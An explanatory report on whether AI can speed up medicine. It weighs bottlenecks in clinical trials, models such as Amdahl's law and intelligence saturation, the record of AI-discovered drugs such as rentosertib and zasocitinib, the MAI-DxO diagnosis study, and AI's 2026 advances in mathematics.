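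McCarty retells a story from Sam Rodriques, who heads the research organisation FutureHouse. One of his laboratory's projects kept failing, and his team took six months to discover that a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and disrupting a reaction. Rodriques argues that a robot would have needed to notice an oily film on the dish. But the team spent those months looking for the cause rather than waiting on slow cells, and a more intelligent system with a good camera might have found it in days.

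### More than 200 diseases

"Cancer" is a name for over 200 diseases, which affect different cells and parts of the body. Even a single tumour contains cells that have gone wrong in different ways. Javorsky notes that the standard list of traits that cancers share, the "hallmarks of cancer", grew from 6 in 2000 to at least 14 in 2022. Closer study has made the disease look more complicated, and she expects that to continue.

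An AI that can run millions of copies of itself could work on all 200 diseases at once, so their number alone is not much of an obstacle. Their variety is a bigger obstacle in trials. Javorsky gives the example of a drug that works remarkably well in 30% of patients but fails its trial because regulators judge the average result.

A trial can be much smaller if it enrols only patients who would respond to the drug. The usual sample-size formula calls for 16/*d*² patients per group, where *d* is the effect size. Suppose a drug has a large effect (*d* = 0.8) in 30% of patients and none in the rest. The average effect is then 0.24, so each group needs about 280 patients. If doctors could pick out the patients who respond, 25 per group would be enough. They would have to screen about 170 people to find those 50, but the trial itself would be eleven times smaller. Finding a marker that identifies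 such patients is largely a problem of recognising patterns, so more intelligence would help directly.

Earlier diagnosis would also help, even without a separate cure for every type of cancer. Demsas points out that nearly all patients with localised breast cancer survive five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early detection, because survival is measured from diagnosis, so a patient diagnosed earlier is recorded as surviving longer even if she dies no later.

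### Profits and records

A treatment can work and still not reach patients. Javorsky's example is halicin, an antibiotic researchers discovered with AI in 2020. She says patients still can't get it because antibiotics don't make money. That is probably part of the reason, but the 2020 tests were in cells and mice, and drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to market. It has been only six.

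Osteoporosis, which weakens bones after the menopause, is a better example. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (February 2026), explains that researchers have an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, which loses bone much as women do. Results in these rats reliably predict how a drug will perform. About 84% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Even so, only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

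Companies lost interest even though they had a reliable way to choose good drugs before testing them in people, which is what AI promises to provide. Having to compete with cheap older drugs probably put them off too. But Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research that suggests slow trials discourage investment. Blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts early measurements in place of survival, attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours, where it does so only about half the time. The study estimated that reaching the market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%.

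Poor records are another obstacle. Hospitals designed electronic health records mainly for billing and daily operations, and *The Hidden Bottleneck in AI-Driven Oncology* describes cancer registries that use different coding standards and store genetic results separately from scans. AI may well be good at reconciling these records, since much of the work is tedious reading, but it can't recover a measurement that nobody wrote down. Javorsky adds that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI that learned from the published literature would also learn the mistakes in it.

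### How much a slow step costs

Bottlenecks matter so much because of some simple arithmetic, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a process runs *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole process speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 40% of the work in a ten-year process ten times faster, that part shrinks from four years to 0.4 (about five months), but the other six years don't change. The whole process then takes 6.4 years, which is only 1.56 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would still take six years, a gain of 1.67 times. To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the time it takes.

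Drug development is less favourable than this example. Trials and regulatory review take 10.5 years on average, according to the trade association BIO. If a drug takes 15 years, only 4.5 of them come before the first human trial, and eliminating them would make the process 1.43 times faster. Amdahl's law measures how long one chain of steps takes. Jones's lower requirement, that AI take over about half of research tasks to speed up a field tenfold, concerns the pace of research across the whole field.

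Thinking and physical work can also limit each other when they happen side by side. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu built a model of this for the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, combine physical capacity *P* and intelligence *I* into output *Y*:

*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical work, and ρ measures how easily thinking can replace it. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, so each is worth less without the other. In the simplest case, with equal weights and ρ = −1, the formula becomes *Y* = 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*). If *I* and *P* start equal, output equals *P*. Ten times the intelligence raises output to 1.82*P*, a hundred times raises it to 1.98*P*, and no amount of intelligence can raise it above 2*P*. A hospital with unlimited diagnostic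 skill but the same beds, scanners and nurses would be in roughly this position.

Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". The ceiling depends heavily on the two numbers. The table below shows it for several values, always starting from equal amounts of intelligence and physical capacity. Except for the simple case in the first row, all the values come from the ranges they tested.

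| Weight on physical work (τ) | Ease of replacement (ρ) | Most that unlimited intelligence can multiply output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.35 | −0.67 | 4.8 times |
| 0.2 (their baseline) | −0.67 | 11 times |
| 0.1 | −0.67 | 31 times |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 9.8 million times |

In their baseline, the ceiling is about eleven times, which would allow Amodei's tenfold. But they chose the weight of 0.2 for illustration and borrowed ρ from studies of how American manufacturers swap machines for workers. Nobody has measured either number for medicine. If ρ is even slightly above zero, there is no ceiling. The model is a good explanation of why intelligence might saturate, but we can't use it to predict whether medicine would saturate at twice today's output or at a million times. It also holds *P* fixed, while a rich AI company could build more laboratories.

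### More cures, each of them slow

Optimists have a strong reply to Amdahl's law. The law applies to latency, the time it takes to develop each cure, while patients as a group also care about throughput, the number of cures per year.

Suppose 500 drugs enter human trials each year and 10% succeed, the rate Teslo uses. That produces 50 new drugs a year, about what the FDA approves now. If AI supplied five times as many candidates and doubled their chance of success, 500 new drugs would arrive each year. Each might still take ten years, but medicine would advance ten times as fast once the first of them arrived. Better candidates would help even without extra trials. If half of the original 500 succeeded, 250 new drugs would arrive each year.

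Even if five times as many drug trials began in 2028, drugs that took ten years to get through them would not reach patients until 2038, at the end of the period that Amodei's forecasts imply. That many trials would also need about five times as many patients, doctors and clinics, unless the trials got smaller.

*Uneven Frontiers*, from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled while approvals have stayed at about 50 a year. This may be partly because recent candidates have not had time to finish their trials. Crowding among rival companies probably contributes too. For approvals to rise as optimists hope, AI has to make candidates better or more varied, not just more numerous.

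Optimists also argue that the slow steps could be sped up. A commenter on *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a superintelligence running trillions of experiments on small chips that hold living cells, reversing ageing in worms for quick feedback, and inventing scanners that don't harm what they scan. The commenter also suggests simulating decades of human trials from first principles, but the arithmetic on atoms makes that nearly impossible. The chips are more plausible. The cells on them would grow no faster, but they could grow side by side, and a chip that mimicked human organs well could screen out bad drugs before any patient took them. That could help a lot, because by Javorsky's figure 97% of cures in mice fail in people.

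Her own plan for curing cancer includes better laboratory models of human disease and validated biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what a disease is doing. Validating biomarkers would shorten trials from a decade to a few years, and she considers it "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine". A far more intelligent researcher would probably help with a technical problem, so her claim that medicine is not limited by intelligence is too strong. Her claim that an AI would still need measurements from real people to solve this problem is more convincing.

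### Would a better drug need a shorter trial?

Early in 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that clinical trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replied that Amodei had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better drugs fail less often, but researchers still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait to see what happens. Osteoporosis trials, for example, succeed more often than most but still take years.

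Amodei did not repeat the one-year figure in his June 2026 essay on AI policy, but he argued there that stronger drugs allow smaller trials. He is right, and stronger drugs also allow shorter trials. In a trial that counts events such as heart attacks or deaths, researchers need about 31/(ln *h*)² events, where *h* is the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group. They need about 250 events to show that a drug works if it cuts the rate by 30%, but only about 22 if it cuts the rate by 70%. In a trial of 10,000 people, half of them untreated, where 2% of the untreated group would have an event each year, reaching those totals would take nearly a year and a half for the first drug and about two months for the second.

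Teslo's rule therefore holds for drugs that are only more likely to work, but it holds less well for drugs with much stronger effects, the kind Amodei expects. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she doesn't regard this as a general solution.

Safety testing limits how small a trial can be. If researchers want to be 95% confident that a side effect strikes fewer than 1 person in 1,000, they have to treat about 3,000 people and see no cases. That number stays the same however well the drug works, and if a harm takes three years to appear, the trial has to run that long to observe it. Amodei hopes AI will predict such harms. Javorsky agrees that AI is already doing well at this, because it can learn from large libraries of compounds with known effects. But Amodei also expects AI to create entirely new forms of treatment,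 and nobody has such a library for those.

Amodei and Teslo both expect AI to design better drugs, think regulation slows trials more than it should, and want more surrogate endpoints. These early measurements can mislead, however. In 1989, a large American trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack made patients more likely to die.

To speed up clinical trials, Amodei would let AI analysis replace some tests and even some volunteers. He proposes synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare treated patients with a group built from existing data, so that they can recruit fewer people. He also wants "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval", and asks regulators not to be excessively sceptical of treatments that "work really well out of the blue". But *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's centre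 for health law, expects companies to push for smaller and shorter trials, and warns that the FDA must not let faster discovery become an excuse for weaker evidence.

Teslo wants more and earlier testing in humans. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals, so she doubts they can predict a drug's effects in people with near certainty without much more human data. She favours the Australian system, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator. In the United States, they must also apply to the FDA. People in the industry told her that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. The FDA has begun to move towards this approach, with a 2027 budget request that includes a faster notification route for some early trials, according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026).

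Both plans have the same circular problem. AI could help find good surrogate endpoints, but scientists can only confirm them with results from trials that run at today's speed. Even when those results exist, getting an endpoint qualified can be slow. For bone density in osteoporosis trials, it took researchers 12 years. Teslo blames this on data scattered among companies, weak funding and an opaque approval process, rather than a lack of scientific ability. An AI could have analysed the data quickly, but only after the companies shared it.

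## What has AI delivered in medicine so far?

AI's best-known success in biology is AlphaFold, a program for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold uses the order of the amino acids to predict where the atoms will sit in the folded chain. It also gives each part of the chain a confidence score, so biologists can see how far to trust the prediction.

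The problem suited AI for the reasons Hassabis gave at Stanford. It had a clear objective and a large public database of known structures. Researchers could also test their programs in a contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and invited researchers to predict them. Because the answers are unpublished, programs cannot have memorised them. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable with laboratory results.

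By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had put more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures online for free. A chemist looking for a drug against a protein that nobody has imaged can now start from its predicted shape instead of waiting for a laboratory to determine the structure. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how a protein fits together with DNA or with a small molecule such as a drug.

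These gains come early in drug development, and they are limited. Companies already had laboratory structures for many of the proteins that interested them most. When DeepMind first ran AlphaFold on nearly all human proteins, it made confident predictions for only about 58% of the amino acids, partly because many proteins have floppy stretches with no fixed shape. Proteins also change shape, but AlphaFold usually predicts only one. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, such predictions can support a drug project when the target protein spends most of its time in one shape that a drug can bind to.

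Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking that protein will help a patient, and many drugs fail because blocking their target doesn't help. AlphaFold's breakthrough came six years ago and a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so most drugs that began with one of its predictions aren't due until the 2030s.

### What makes a drug "AI-discovered"?

Companies use AI to find a drug target, design a molecule, predict how the molecule will behave, or do all three. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. A drug that a chemist improved with one machine learning program can therefore carry the same label as one whose target and structure both came from AI.

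No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on 18 November 2026, though a very generous definition would include the arthritis pill baricitinib. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and picked out baricitinib. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths, and the FDA approved it for hospitalised COVID-19 patients in 2022. Incyte's chemists had invented the drug years earlier, so AI found only a new use for it. Getting from the search to approval took only two years because doctors already knew the drug's safety record and had plenty of patients to test it on.

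### Safer molecules, the same uncertain biology

The best-known count of how these drugs perform is from 2024. Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Their broad definition included vaccines, repurposed drugs and compounds aimed at targets AI found. As *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* recounts, 21 of the 24 compounds with Phase 1 results succeeded, or about 87%. Four of 10 succeeded in Phase 2.

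With so few drugs, chance could have greatly affected these success rates. The 95% confidence interval is 69% to 96% for Phase 1 and 17% to 69% for Phase 2. The size of the advantage also depends on the comparison. The AI drugs' Phase 1 rate is 40 percentage points above Norstella's industry-wide rate of 47%, but only 17 points above the rate of about 70% in the FDA's guide for patients.

The usual explanation for the pattern is that the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether people tolerate it and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 tests the biological hypothesis that acting on the molecule's target will change the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at producing molecules with good drug-like properties but does not yet reduce the risk that the biological hypothesis is wrong.

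The advantage of AI programmes in Phase 1 may come partly from choosing easier projects. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, argue that most of these programmes work on established biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

A fairer test would compare AI drugs with similar drugs from similar companies. The IQVIA Institute attempts this in its 2026 report for small and young firms, which it calls emerging biopharma companies. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1 over the most recent three years. This was a "substantial advantage" over programmes without AI at companies of the same type and size. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs had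 gone through Phase 3 to compare.

This is better evidence than the 2024 count, because the researchers checked that each programme had used AI and compared small firms with small firms. The sample was still small, and Roland's article gives no success rate for the comparison group, so readers can't tell how large the advantage is. Matching companies by size also doesn't answer Bender's objection, since the AI firms may have picked safer projects. Success rates across the industry did not change.

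Roland adds that most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew, and fewer used it to find the target. When a drug designed this way fails in Phase 2, the faulty idea about the disease usually came from people. Equal Phase 2 rates are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can choose targets well.

### What a Phase 1 gain is worth

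At Norstella's industry pass rates, about 6.7% of drugs that enter human trials are approved. The table shows that figure recalculated with one pass rate changed at a time and the rates for later stages kept the same.

| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry rates, 2014 to 2023 | 47% | 28% | 6.7% |
| Phase 1 at the IQVIA rate for AI programmes | 75% | 28% | 10.6% |
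| Phase 1 at the 2024 rate for AI drugs | 87.5% | 28% | 12.4% |
| Every drug passes Phase 1 | 100% | 28% | 14.2% |
| Phase 1 unchanged, Phase 2 twice as good | 47% | 56% | 13.3% |

Even if every drug passed Phase 1, about six in seven would fail later. Santoro (2026), in ProMarket, cites a similar Boston Consulting Group estimate, in which the odds of approval rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. Both calculations assume that the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 are as likely to work as the others, and the IQVIA comparison gives some support for this assumption.

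Nearly doubling the odds saves less money than it might seem to. At the industry's success rates, one approved drug requires about 15 Phase 1 trials, 7 Phase 2 trials and 2 Phase 3 trials. Raising the Phase 1 success rate to 75% cuts the number of Phase 1 trials to about 9 but doesn't change the other two numbers. Santoro puts the average cost at about $4 million for a Phase 1 study, $13 million for Phase 2 and $20 million or often far more for Phase 3. On those figures, the trials behind one approval cost about $191 million, and the better Phase 1 rate saves about $22 million, or 12%.

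### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the drug that comes closest to what the AI companies have in mind. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. About 5 million people have it, and patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an article from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the drug's first trial in patients. Existing drugs slow the damage but can't stop or reverse it.

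AI contributed at both early steps. Insilico's software picked out a protein called TNIK as a target, partly from data on which genes are active in diseased tissue. One of the trial's lead investigators said nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. A generative system, which proposes new molecules much as a chatbot proposes text, then designed compounds to fit a pocket in the protein. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from finding the target to choosing a candidate in roughly 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the industry's usual time at three to five years.

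After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a small, early Phase 2 trial, called Phase 2a, at 21 sites in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and that patients stayed on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

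The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. In the results, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost 20.3. Doctors regard a change of roughly 80 millilitres as large enough to matter. Encouragingly, larger doses had larger effects, and blood markers of scarring also fell, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

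However, each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group as a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. If results on the top dose varied about as much, the 119-millilitre gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 136 millilitres either way, so a drug that did nothing could have produced the same result by luck. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, though patients on the top dose reported less trouble with coughing. The investigators asked for longer trials in more varied patients.

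Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in that larger trial, which it called the world's first Phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. The claim is carefully worded, because another company, Generate Biomedicines, had started Phase 3 trials in January of an asthma antibody that it says it optimised using AI. Insilico's trial will follow about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year. If it splits them evenly between drug and placebo, the margin of error should be about a third of what it was in Phase 2a, small enough to confirm an effect of the size seen there.

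The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Santoro wrote that the first group of AI-designed drugs would have faced its decisive test by the end of 2026, which was too early for this drug. The result will matter beyond lung disease because an AI system chose the drug's target as well as its molecule. A success would show that AI can correctly pick a new target, although one drug can't show how often it would.

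### Zasocitinib and the failures

A psoriasis pill called zasocitinib will probably reach the market first. Takeda, which bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion, expects an FDA decision in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger than for rentosertib. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. Takeda also tested it directly against Sotyktu, an older pill that acts on the same enzyme, TYK2. Zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu.

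BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* credits AI with designing zasocitinib, but Nimbus does not. Its scientists used physics simulations together with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its research president, Peter Tummino, has said he would not call a compound that dates from 2020 the first AI-approved drug. The drug's target was also already known, since the FDA had approved Sotyktu, which acts on the same target, in 2022. Zasocitinib clears the skin of two and a half times as many patients as Sotyktu, which is a real benefit. It is good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule once the right target is known, but it is not evidence that AI can find the cause of a disease.

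Several other candidates have failed:

- Exscientia's DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was among the first AI-designed drugs in human trials. Its developers dropped it after Phase 1 even though it appeared safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.
- Recursion gave up REC-994, its leading candidate, in 2025 after early signs of a benefit did not last.
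- Verge Genomics's drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports.
- BenevolentAI cut jobs after its main drug failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists it alongside a second Exscientia programme, which the company stopped when a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that kind did little.

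More than nine in ten ordinary drugs that enter trials also fail, so a handful of failures doesn't show that AI makes worse drugs. But those failures are evidence against the idea that AI can already predict what will work in a patient.

### Old AI in new trials

All of these drugs came from narrow AI tools that are now out of date. Exscientia's drug entered trials in 2020, the year Nimbus identified zasocitinib, and Insilico chose rentosertib in early 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. Trial results arriving in 2026 therefore reflect the AI of about 2020 and can't show how well a far more capable system would choose targets. Sceptics read too much into the 40% success rate in Phase 2 when they cite it as a limit on future AI, but the clinical record isn't evidence that such a system would do better either.

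The record is a better guide to how long drug development takes, since human biology has not changed since 2020. Rentosertib's Phase 3 results are due more than eight and a half years after Insilico chose the molecule. If a superintelligence had found the target and designed the same drug in an afternoon, it would have saved the 18 months Insilico spent on those steps, and the results would be due in spring 2028 instead of October 2029. A better drug might also have allowed shorter trials, as Amodei argues.

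### Diagnosis

AI has advanced further and faster in diagnosis, where doctors already know the right answers to thousands of past cases and no new drug has to pass trials. The most striking result comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The company titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, works on top of general language models from other companies.

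Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. Another compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

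MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks for errors. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden during development, partly in case a model's training data already included the answers.

The published scores are in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

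| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, a ratio of 1.7 compared with 2.3 on the other set. The physicians were generalists working alone. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that in a real hospital they would send many of the hardest patients to specialists, whom Microsoft did not test. The study shows that the AI beats an unaided generalist at this task by a wide margin, but not how it would compare with a good team.

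Simulated cases leave out other parts of the job. The AI received each finding as a tidy sentence, whereas real patients forget things, contradict themselves and leave out what embarrasses them. For tests that the original doctors had never run, the model supplying results from the case file invented plausible ones. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, both real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems. They found none that gave away the diagnosis, so the invented results probably did little to distort the scores. A larger problem is that the journal's cases all involve patients with serious or unusual conditions, so the test can't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The study also didn't follow anyone's treatment or recovery.

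Diagnosis gives a more current view of what stronger AI can do than drug trials do, because researchers can test a new model within days of its release. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 49% of the cases without Microsoft's MAI-DxO system. OpenAI's o3, released about a year later, solved 79% on its own. Adding MAI-DxO raised o3's score only to 80%, but cut the estimated cost of tests and visits from $7,850 a case to $2,397. Neither OpenAI model was a specialised medical tool, so better general AI has already brought better results on this kind of medical problem.

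That supports part of the promise, because quicker and more accurate diagnosis would save patients whose diseases doctors can treat but often miss, perhaps most of all in places with few doctors. It would do much less for someone with ALS, because even after a correct diagnosis, the available drugs barely slow the disease. Microsoft now plans to move from simulations to patients in a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where people will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. The company has not given a start date.

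## Does AI's success in mathematics carry over to laboratory science?

Mathematicians don't have to grow cells or recruit patients, and in 2026 AI changed their subject faster than it has changed any part of medicine. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI says almost every result came from one AI agent working from one prompt, as summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

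*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly one in 17. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. The higher figure would pay a postdoctoral researcher for three or four months.

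In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compared the wave of results with the historical record by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting solutions over time. Mathematicians and AI systems between them resolved 32 of the 100 most discussed problems in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved it in November.

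Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year. On this measure mathematics sped up about seventyfold, far more than the tenfold that Amodei predicted for biology. The rate can't last, because AI is working through a backlog and would finish the list by early 2028 at this pace. The list also contains only questions that somebody had already stated precisely, so solving them is little evidence that AI can think of good new ones.

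Only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release. These figures are evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples because a computer can search for them.

### What VP ≠ VNP means

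On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture about four hours apart, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had posed the conjecture in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant, which Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains. To get the permanent, you pick one number from each row, never using the same column twice, and multiply your picks together. You do this in every possible way and add up the products. To get the determinant, you subtract half of the products instead of adding them. For a table holding the numbers 1 to 9 in order, the permanent is 450 and the determinant is 0, according to Gil's *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (2026).

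A table with three rows allows six ways of picking, but one with 30 rows allows about 2.7 × 10³². Students learn a shortcut for the determinant that takes about 18,000 steps for 30 rows. The best known method for the permanent takes tens of billions of steps, and the work roughly doubles with every extra row. Valiant conjectured that no shortcut made of additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps limited to a fixed power of the number of rows, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰.

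Anthropic's proof confirms this by showing that the number of steps is at least about

*n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))

where *n* is the number of rows and *c* is some positive constant. The exponent keeps growing with *n*, so the total eventually overtakes any fixed power. It grows very slowly, and to double it you have to replace *n* by its eighth power. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. Both are still far below the cost of the best known method, notes the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

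Both proofs seem to start with a difficult step that compresses the calculation. They end with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that had targeted a closely related question. Nobody had to build an instrument or collect a measurement first, so what had been missing since 1979 was the right idea. In the CRISPR case, by contrast, biologists spent years without the viral DNA sequences that explained what they had seen.

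The result doesn't settle the more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Ordinary computers can manipulate 0s and 1s in ways that go beyond adding and multiplying, and some method of that kind might still solve these problems quickly. 张 reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks settling P versus NP will need new methods. Aaronson raised his confidence that P doesn't equal NP from 95% to 96%.

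A proof that no shortcut exists has no direct medical use, and few of the other results have an immediate use either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas in them. He also described an AI-generated method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. The method removes a factor from the running time that had bothered theorists for decades, but that factor is never more than about four for any network that could physically exist.

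### Why mathematics came first

Mathematicians can check an answer with little work. About 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. A person still has to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem, but that is usually much less work than checking a long proof. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean. It invites anyone to have an AI agent try one, and a proof checker checks whether the agent has succeeded.

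Mistakes in mathematics also take less work to find, because a careful reader can catch them without a clinical trial. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

If an idea costs *g* to generate and *t* to test, and a share *p* of ideas succeed, then each success costs (*g* + *t*)/*p* on average. In mathematics *t* can be close to zero, so a model can fail 16 times out of 17 and each success can still be cheap. In medicine, testing accounts for most of the cost. At Santoro's figure of $13 million for a Phase 2 trial and a pass rate of 28%, each drug that passes costs about $46 million in Phase 2 trials alone, even if AI supplies the molecules for free. To lower that cost, AI has to make better guesses, not just more of them, or help make the trial cheaper.

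Checkable answers also help companies build the models. A company can give a model many problems, mark its attempts automatically and train it on the ones that worked. Companies can't do this with treatments for Alzheimer's disease, because they have no automatic way to check whether a treatment works.

The ease of checking proofs may not fully explain AI's success in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two otherwise almost unrelated problems. A model trained on most of the literature can try a technique wherever it might fit, while a human expert knows only a few fields well. This advantage should carry over to biology, where the literature is also too large for anyone to read, but the experiments needed to test the resulting ideas would be as slow as before.

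### An enzyme system found in 21 hours

Searching existing data is the part of biology that most resembles mathematics. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system that, like CRISPR, includes repeated stretches of DNA. The discovery prompted Amodei to restate his forecast that month. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that the agents had "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists.

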